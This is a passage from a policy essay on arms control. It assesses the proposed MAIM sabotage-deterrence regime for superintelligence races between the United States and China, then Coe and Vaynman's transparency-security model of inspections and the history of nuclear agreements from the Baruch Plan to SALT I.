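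Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, gives four reasons to expect mistakes. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 seems to have surprised American officials. Progress could come too quickly for governments to respond. Rivals would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many of them at several sites. Spying that reveals how far a rival has got can also reveal how to catch up, so the rival has good reason to resist it.

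An intelligence agency can miss a real bid for dominance or raise a false alarm. If real bids are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of China making a bid in a given year is 5 percent. American intelligence would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, and would wrongly report one 10 percent of the time when there was none. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 percent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 percent. About two alarms in three would be false, even with fairly good intelligence.

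Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it could take days or weeks. If it is that fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would move the line earlier. This would allow more time to respond, but the line would also cover more ordinary research, causing more false alarms.

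They also say the line doesn't have to be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Mueller partly agrees, since a precise line lets an opponent go right up to it. But a grid failure would be obvious to everyone, while the point at which AI research no longer needs people may not be obvious even to the company doing it.

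### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Sabotage can stop an AI programme even if the threat of sabotage does not deter a country from pursuing it. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country loses its programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival sabotages it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad for the country, the threat gives it little reason to give up.

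*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal study of the race to AGI, contains a formula for nuclear war that helps to show the difference:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V* is the minimum value of victory that makes a first strike worth trying. I is what the attacker gives up to make the attempt, π is the chance of success, and D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails. Suppose I is 1, π is 0.1, and D is 1,000 because the enemy will retaliate with nuclear weapons. Victory must then be worth at least 9,010 for a first strike to make sense.

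The same formula can describe a bid for superintelligence under MAIM. Here I is the cost of the project and π is the chance that it survives sabotage, again 0.1. If sabotage destroys only the project, the further damage, D, is 0. The prize then has to be worth just 10 times the project's cost to justify the bid. A leader who believes that superintelligence brings world dominance would surely value it more than that. Deterring such a leader would require threatening much worse damage, which makes war more likely.

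Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to stop or negotiate would reveal its intentions. It might also choose less risky methods if its rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. These benefits are real, but they amount to delay and information, which is less than "deterrence" usually means.

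Sabotage may also be difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would be easy, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, and most laboratories have poor security. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. Spare capacity that can take over after an attack makes this harder still. If a project can continue at any one of four sites, and each attack has an independent 90 percent chance of success, the attacker has only about a 66 percent chance of stopping the project. The United States can afford more spare capacity than China can, so the threat of sabotage may not be very mutual.

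In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether these measures are needed, because the United States and China are probably only months apart, which makes a decisive lead less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. The evidence so far neither confirms nor rules this out.

### How the threatened country would respond

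Under MAIM, governments would leave their own AI projects open to sabotage. Mueller assumes they are more likely to want to avoid being attacked, and groups the ways of doing this into three approaches.

The first is to "protect and preempt". A country can defend, hide or harden its data centres, or build spares. It pays most of the costs in advance, and it must protect a great deal, since an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Private companies own most of the American targets and may resist measures that slow them down. Mueller also includes striking a rival's offensive capabilities before the rival can use them, which could start a major war between the United States and China.

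A country can instead "threaten and respond", deterring an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gains. This relies on forces that the United States and China already have, but the threats have to be credible. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that even a small chance of their use can deter a large attack, but few people would believe a nuclear threat over a damaged server hall. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry sounds proportionate, but a country that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its weaker industry in exchange for damaging the leader's. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, which the attacker might not believe. American and Russian leaders have both failed to carry out threats of this kind in the past decade.

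The third approach is to "reassure and reward", so that the rival is content not to attack. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought their position would otherwise become hopeless. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race decisively might feel the same. Transparency and joint development could make losing look less dreadful. But sharing technology also increases the rival's ability to attack, and a government that is racing hard will struggle to appear harmless.

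These approaches conflict with each other and with MAIM. Mueller points out that a country can't maximise both protection, which deters an attack, and vulnerability, which reassures a rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres placed away from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians, but Mueller notes that placing likely targets near civilians can discourage an attack by making escalation more likely. A government that follows the MAIM advice makes sabotage safer for its rival, as intended, but a president would probably find this hard to defend to Congress.

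American policy research is moving towards protecting the country's own AI assets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for a framework to make attacks on those assets less frequent and less severe. It recommends stating clearly what would provoke a response while keeping the possible responses private, and warns against revealing weaknesses in doing so. If the United States and a rival both succeeded in protecting their AI industries this way, neither could rely on sabotage to stop the other.

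### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the threat of sabotage can work without attribution, but attribution matters a great deal for what happens after an attack. They want early, limited acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that can't tell who damaged its data centre, or whether the damage was an accident, won't receive the warning and may blame the wrong country. But if it knows who was responsible, its leaders will be under pressure to retaliate.

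According to Mueller, attacks that are subtle enough to deny may also have more limited effects, while no country could bomb American data centres anonymously. A saboteur therefore has to choose between an attack that may not achieve much and one that may start a war. Arnold describes how fear could increase the risk of war. If American leaders think that China will attack once the United States gets close to superintelligence, they have a reason to attack first, and Chinese leaders can anticipate this.

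Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison was not reassuring when they made it in September 2025, and five months later the United States was at war with Iran. China, unlike Iran, could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. MAIM faces a legal difficulty too. Mueller notes that striking just before an enemy attacks may be lawful, but that attacking to prevent a more distant danger usually isn't. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for superintelligence close to an act of war and expect other governments to adopt this view, though there is little sign of that so far.

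Any sabotage would also take place alongside other disputes, such as the one over Taiwan. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Chip controls might add to that risk, because China has less to lose from the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories if it already can't buy their best chips.

Several of MAIM's critics would put less weight on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience has an advantage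 in a security dilemma because a spare data centre protects its owner without giving it much new power to attack. However, some of it would look like ordinary expansion to a rival, since a spare data centre also adds computing capacity.

### Using the same tools to enforce an agreement

Chip controls and threats of sabotage could both support an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI. Washington could license chips to China only as long as China kept the agreement. Much of the information exporters must now collect about their customers would also help monitor chips under a treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors would use the threat of sabotage to get inspectors into data centres, since a government might rather show a rival what it is doing than leave it to guess. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, and doubt that wary rivals would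 accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

An agreement would remove some of the problems these tools have when one country uses them alone. The parties would have settled in advance what counts as a violation, and inspectors would produce fewer false alarms than spies. A government that complied would also get something in return. But Mueller warns that promises of reward, like threats, can lack credibility, because states can abandon agreements and cut off trade. China would need some assurance that complying would bring it chips and keep its data centres safe. That assurance is harder to give because American chip policy changed direction several times between January 2025 and November 2026, though China had done little to cause the changes.

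## What arms control is for, and why it is rare

Jervis remarked that any theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes war. John Maurer builds on this in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finding that people who want to limit weapons disagree about what causes war and so want different agreements.

### Disarmament, stability and advantage

Some people blame war on arms manufacturers, military establishments and the attitudes they spread, and see disarmament as the purpose of arms control. They hope that agreements will shrink arsenals and weaken the institutions that profit from war, and they will accept a modest treaty as a step in that direction. Critics reply that large arms industries may be a result of political conflict rather than its cause, and that a country that disarms may no longer deter anyone.

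Schelling and Halperin wanted arms control to create stability. On this view, certain weapons cause war, especially those that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. An agreement should restrict those weapons and leave alone the ones that are hard to destroy, such as missiles on submarines. Supporters of this view tend to want permanent rules because they think the danger comes from the weapons themselves. Critics doubt that governments can sort weapons into safe and dangerous ones.

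Others blame particular states, which may be aggressive because of their ideology, their troubles at home or their growing power. If they are right, peace depends on the other states being stronger, and the purpose of arms control is to gain an advantage. A victor can impose one-sided limits, as Sparta did when it destroyed the walls and navy of Athens. Between undefeated rivals, the methods are subtler. Equal limits can hurt one side more if they cover weapons that side is better at making, and an agreement can delay a competition until a country is better prepared. Governments that seek advantage expect to drop agreements when circumstances change.

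Arms control is a realist tool because states can use it to gain an advantage, which fits Mearsheimer's advice to do at least as well as the other side in any deal. Dodge and Hochberg suspect China of seeking such an advantage from limits on AI.

The other side's reasons for signing are less obvious. Maurer suggests that a government might be tricked, or that a weak leader might want the credit at home. The two sides might also disagree about how an agreement will work out in the long run, or each might gain something different, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten of America's. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan much stronger close to home.

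Officials in one government may also want the same agreement for opposite reasons. Some of President Nixon's advisers supported the 1972 treaty on missile defences because they thought such defences were dangerous, while others wanted to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology improved. Maurer thinks agreements that serve several purposes last longest. Even a government that only wants an advantage won't get it if the other side secretly ignores the limits.

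### Why fear of cheating is only part of the answer

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat the rarity of these agreements as a puzzle, because two states that can roughly foresee how an arms race will end could agree to that outcome at the start and save the money.

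Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete to explain the rarity of arms control by each side's fear that the other will cheat. A state that intends to comply can prove it by letting inspectors in. With enough inspectors, any cheating would be discovered at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. A full explanation must therefore also cover why states refuse to admit enough inspectors.

They argue that arms control is rare because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal (the security requirement). The conflict between these requirements is the transparency-security trade-off.

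### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that may arm and one that monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either offers a division of whatever they are disputing or acts against the arming state at some loss to itself, for example by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. A successful attempt becomes public immediately, because a state with a new weapon wants others to know about it, but a failed attempt may stay secret.

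Without a deal, the arming state tries to arm, and the other side tolerates this, matches it or attacks. The arming state also keeps inspectors out to avoid giving its rival an edge in a conflict. It is not trying to hide what it is doing, because in the model everyone knows.

Under a deal, the monitoring state makes more generous offers for as long as it detects no cheating. If it relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible if and only if

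δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

- δ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that measures how much a state values the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- k is the cost of an attempt.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from a deal because they avoid the costs of arming or conflict.
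- G is how much better off the arming state would be if it were newly armed than if its rival caught and punished it.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the prize, minus the cost. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose. It loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon is then public, or if the attempt fails and the monitoring state notices. The reward can't be worth more than S, because the monitoring state would then be better off without a deal.

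Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.1 and S is 2. If G is 5, the right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.375. The left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ must be at least 0.185/1.71, or about 11 percent. If G is 15, the right side rises to 1.325 and τ must be at least about 66 percent. The numbers in this example are invented, and S and G are held fixed for simplicity. In the full model, both follow from what each side would get with and without a conflict.

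| Case | Chance of detection needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Prize of 5 | 11% |
| Prize of 5, with attempts twice as likely to succeed (λ = 0.2) | 31% |
| Prize of 15 | 66% |
| Prize of 15, with twice the surplus (S = 4) | 28% |

Even an 11 percent chance of detection per period is more demanding than it sounds, because a cheater who keeps trying runs that risk again in every period. At 11 percent, the cheater would get its weapon before being detected about half the time. At 66 percent, it would succeed about one time in seven.

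A total ban can be harder to police than a ceiling because a state can gain more by cheating on it. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much less when the other side already has a hundred.

### What inspectors add and what they give away

If spies and satellites aren't good enough, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if the inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. They reason that a state that learns of cheating at once is no worse off than if it had never made a deal, so it loses nothing by trying one.

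Gray would have disagreed, and Trachtenberg (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues similarly that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because they want to displace the United States as the leading power. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a state with such aims would sign, because it would save the cost of arming and receive concessions for its restraint. Trachtenberg could fairly reply that American voters might not want to make concessions to China in return for restraint. The argument about losing nothing also has a gap, because a country that has closed its shipyards under an agreement can't respond to cheating as quickly as one that never stopped building. Early warning alone therefore doesn't restore its earlier position.

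Once inspectors can learn useful secrets, a deal has to meet a further condition:

1 + δX − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what the monitoring state would get from attacking or outbuilding its rival with the help of what the inspectors had seen. N is the value to the arming state of being newly armed. C is what it would get if it expelled the inspectors, tried to arm and failed. The right side is everything the two states have to divide between them over time, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left side adds up what each could get by openly breaking the deal, plus 1 for the current period, which they have already divided. If the total is more than there is to divide, no offer can satisfy both. (The earlier condition still applies, with the higher τ that inspectors provide and with adjusted payoffs if inspections have made an attack more attractive.)

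The condition is easier to read when rearranged. Let D be what the monitoring state would get with no deal, and let S and G have the values they had without inspectors:

X − D ≤ S + k/δ − λG

The left side is now the military benefit that inspections bring to the monitoring state. With the numbers used above, this benefit can be at most 1.6 when the prize is 5, and at most 0.6 when the prize is 15. A bigger prize therefore makes a deal harder because it requires closer inspection and also lowers the limit on this benefit. If no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, the two sides can't make a deal, even though both would like one.

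The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on turning the material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases for work that is small, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Capabilities that resemble civilian ones also need closer inspection, which makes the trade-off worse for limits on AI. Inspection also exposes more in a secretive state with military-run plants than in one with a free press and privately owned factories, which has already revealed much of what an inspector might see.

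Coe and Vaynman see some ways to ease the problem. Better satellites can make inspectors unnecessary. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to believe that it was honest and free of the other side's spies.

In most of the model, one state arms and another monitors it, but the United States and China would each do both. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to that case in an appendix and get similar results, except that a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either side. They also assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm. A low rate of false alarms wouldn't change much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state might face punishment even if it had complied.

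### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons left, yet it kept obstructing the inspectors. The American government took this as evidence that Iraq had something to hide, and invaded in 2003.

Saddam Hussein was mainly hiding information about his own security. The United States was secretly helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected him. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz, who found that nearly all the obstruction happened at sites connected with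 Saddam's security. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American spies couldn't settle the matter from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 1997 American intelligence presumed that the programmes continued and took the lack of evidence as a sign of Iraq's skill at hiding them.

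This is strong evidence that the trade-off can make an innocent state look guilty. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, which is harder to accept. They assume that Washington mainly wanted to end Iraq's weapons programmes, but it was already trying to overthrow Saddam and may have wanted more than that. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with the right to enter the palaces, and the invasion followed four months later anyway. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had more than one reason to keep inspectors at a distance.

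### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s managed to limit their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties restricted the size, total tonnage and guns of these ships without providing for inspections. Inspections were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in full view. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty didn't think a small excess mattered.

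Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military planes because nobody could separate the military industry from the civilian one. Armies were no easier, since a country with conscription could expand its forces quickly. Close supervision could have solved the problem. The Allies had imposed it on Germany after the First World War, and even the French admitted that it had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any deal on armies or air forces, but Britain and the United States resisted them.

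Britain's stocks of war material had fallen so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and it feared that inspectors would show the French it could barely do so. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The American worry fits the theory well, but Britain's fits less neatly because Britain was more afraid of losing a partner's confidence than of giving an enemy an opening to attack.

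Maurer instead reads the Washington treaty as an attempt to make it harder for either side to attack across the Pacific by limiting battleships and bases. Coe and Vaynman looked for this motive in British and American records and found little sign of it. Governments did talk about banning offensive weapons, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. Both readings may be partly right. The ban on new fortifications suggests the negotiators cared about who could attack whom, while the ease of counting ships helps explain why they could limit battleships but not bombers.

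The treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while competition in other arms continued. Germany and Japan cheated and later abandoned the limits. Although the limits were easy to monitor, they didn't last once governments no longer wanted them.

### The Cold War

American officials understood the trade-off long before anyone modelled it. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA concluded that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things, but would also expose more American secrets. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from inspections of atomic research, and the United States to learn more about general conditions in the closed Soviet society. A 1959 Soviet proposal described much the same problem from the Soviet side.

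Washington usually demanded inspections, partly for show, and Moscow usually refused them. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that their own government would not have accepted, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse. In 1984 the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed one such plan for chemical weapons inspections, arguing that the United States shouldn't propose what it couldn't accept. In 1991 Washington opposed stronger checks on biological weapons, mainly to protect its own defensive research, even though the Soviet Union had just turned out to have an enormous secret programme.

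The rivals did sign agreements when the trade-off was mild or absent. In 1959, the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. Later nuclear agreements mostly covered weapons that satellites could count. The main exception was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which became possible after negotiators had narrowed the inspections.

This is the most convincing of the three cases because the same two governments behaved differently when the risk of exposure changed. But the records are lopsided, and much of what scholars know about Soviet motives comes from American officials' guesses. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't mean the trade-off caused all of that spending,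 since some of the races would have continued for other reasons.

### Opposition at home

An older explanation is that domestic politics keeps governments from agreeing. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, complained that the theorists of 1961 had thought hard about inspections and Soviet intentions but very little about how to win support in Washington. In his examples, Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a partial ban because the Joint Chiefs would not support a full one. Nixon did not pursue a ban on MIRVs, partly because the military wanted them. Carter could not get the Senate to approve his treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Miller admits that domestic opposition also protects the country from bad agreements.

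More recent work supports this. *Brakeman or booster?*, a study of 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, found that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate contributed to the decline of arms control after the Cold War. In *No Losers*, Perkovich blames domestic politics that punish compromise, along with new technologies and rivalries among more than two powers.

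*The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, argues that a president can overcome domestic opposition to an arms treaty by making concessions. Most senators can't judge for themselves whether a treaty is safe. If a dovish president proposes one, they may suspect the president wants to cut defence spending whether or not the rival complies. An endorsement from a hawkish senator with expert knowledge can reassure them, but that senator can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Obama agreed to a major modernisation of the American nuclear arsenal to get his treaty with Russia approved. Carter was close to a similar bargain when a series of crises made the concessions he needed to offer too large. A treaty can therefore reduce a country's military effort by much less than its headline figures suggest.

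Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over arms control are largely about cheating, which hawks think is more likely or more dangerous than doves do. Without the trade-off, a government could end these disputes by adopting whatever inspections its most suspicious hawks demanded.

This explanation is persuasive for disputes about verification, but it leaves out people who dislike an agreement for other reasons. The Joint Chiefs wanted MIRVs for their own forces, and perfect inspections of Soviet missiles would not have changed that. Nor would inspections win over a senator who wants to deny the other party's president a success. The trade-off explains why two governments that want an agreement may fail to reach one. Governments often don't want one, and domestic politics helps to explain why.

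### Political upheaval as an opening

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or a wave of protests, can also make arms control more likely by making a government less sure about its rival. A new leader doesn't have to be a reformer to have this effect, as long as the old assessment of the rival no longer seems reliable.

The effect depends on what the government believed before. Suppose it was 90 percent sure that its rival would try to cheat, and a change of leader lowers this to 60 percent. It still expects cheating, but a deal with intrusive inspections may now be worth the risk. Vaynman calls this "risking". If it instead trusted its rival enough to rely on an informal understanding, and upheaval makes it less confident, it may want to put the understanding in writing, with light reporting to confirm that nothing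 has changed. She calls this "hedging".

In her 2014 dissertation, Vaynman tested an earlier version of the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after she controlled for other causes. Her main case is the 1987 missile treaty. American officials were unsure what to make of Mikhail Gorbachev, while his advisers in late 1986 were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's defeat in the midterm elections. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. They therefore considered the trade-off much less severe than the old leadership had.

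Her finding is about averages, and most upheavals produce no treaty. An unstable government may also be a poor partner, because the next change of leader could end the agreement. Since a government can't choose when its rival has a political crisis, it can only have a workable inspection plan ready, which for the missile treaty took two rounds of negotiations between 1980 and 1987.

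## What nuclear arms control achieved and where it failed

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which they keep up to date, that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026. Arms control cannot take all the credit for this 83 percent fall, because most of it came in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended, and no treaty has ever limited how many warheads the nuclear powers may own in total. The main agreements between those powers limited tests, missiles, missile defences and deployed warheads. The effect of these narrower limits on what governments did is much harder to judge.

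### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at nuclear arms control was also the most ambitious. In March 1946 an American government committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The committee doubted that inspections would work, although international inspectors now rely on them, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant. The committee also wanted the authority to be at the forefront of nuclear research, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, because an authority that only enforced rules wouldn't know enough to recognise a new danger.

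President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that Baruch added set penalties for violations and a rule to stop Security Council members from using their veto to escape them, both of which the report had deliberately left out. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. Each government also wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned before controls began, while the United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working.

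The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan's principles by ten votes to none at the end of December 1946, but the Soviet Union abstained. The plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's history of the period.

Softer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up American ones either. This is one man's memory, but the start date of the Soviet programme supports it.

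### Atoms for Peace and the inspectors

By December 1953 both superpowers had large weapons programmes, and international ownership was no longer realistic. That month President Eisenhower proposed a much more limited plan, Atoms for Peace, to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to supervise the sharing.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's records with what they find at its declared nuclear plants. They also seal stored material and monitor it with cameras. If a government takes the material, the inspectors can report it but can't stop it, and the UN Security Council then has to decide how to respond.

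India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq hid a weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the Gulf War exposed that programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but governments can choose whether to accept it. Most governments known to have cheated built secret plants instead of diverting material from inspected ones, which suggests that inspections work fairly well in the places inspectors know about.

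### The hotline and the test bans

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link. The hotline, originally a pair of teletype machines, didn't limit weapons or require inspectors. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, partly so that neither side would misread the other's naval movements. Nobody can show that it prevented a war, but it cost very little and the two countries still have one.

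The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not from technical experts. Each extra inspection was also another chance to spy.

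A technical problem made the argument over a test ban worse, because a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Scientists narrowed the range of reasonable answers, but they couldn't settle how much risk was acceptable through science alone.

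The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning only tests that could be detected from outside a country's borders. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but kept the right to test underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout and is still in force. It did much less to slow the arms race, because the superpowers carried out hundreds more tests underground. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

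Scientists kept working on the problem the diplomats had left. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries designed a worldwide monitoring network but did not negotiate a treaty. They exchanged real data in three large trials between 1984 and 1995 to learn what the network could detect. In a separate experiment in 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured an explosion at each other's test sites. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, credit joint experiments of this kind with changing what both governments thought their instruments could do.

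When negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, diplomats could build on a system that a group of scientists had already tested, and they finished the treaty in under three years. Daley takes this as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, though he calls the group an imperfect model because its work took two decades.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must all ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Dodge complains that the United States has kept to the treaty's terms while its adversaries have active testing programmes. The current accusations are mostly about explosions so small that the treaty's monitoring network might miss them. Large tests have become very rare, and North Korea is the only country to have announced any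 this century.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time. There are now nine, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. (Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so he had a reason to sound alarmed.)

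The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their civilian programmes. In return they get access to civilian technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, cheated, and announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

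The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying. But the treaty made such pressure easier to justify, and inspections gave nervous neighbours some evidence that they didn't need bombs of their own. The treaty also gave countries that abandoned their weapons programmes a recognised way to prove it. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors check its account.

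Egel and Vaynman note that North Korea's departure from the NPT didn't start a rush for nuclear weapons, and that the Security Council could punish Iran for breaking the rules without anyone having to leave the treaty. In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Perkovich notes that the United States abandoned that deal in 2018, although Iran was complying. The NPT survived, but Iran moved much closer to being able to build a bomb.

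The disarmament promise has fared worst. SIPRI reports that all nine nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed final document.

### Limits that satellites could check

In January 1967 President Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. According to Perkovich, Johnson warned that if each side built missile defences and then more missiles to overcome the other's defences, both would face "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. Talks began in 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972.

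The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles for five years. Satellites could count launchers and see large radars, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and a joint commission met to discuss complaints.

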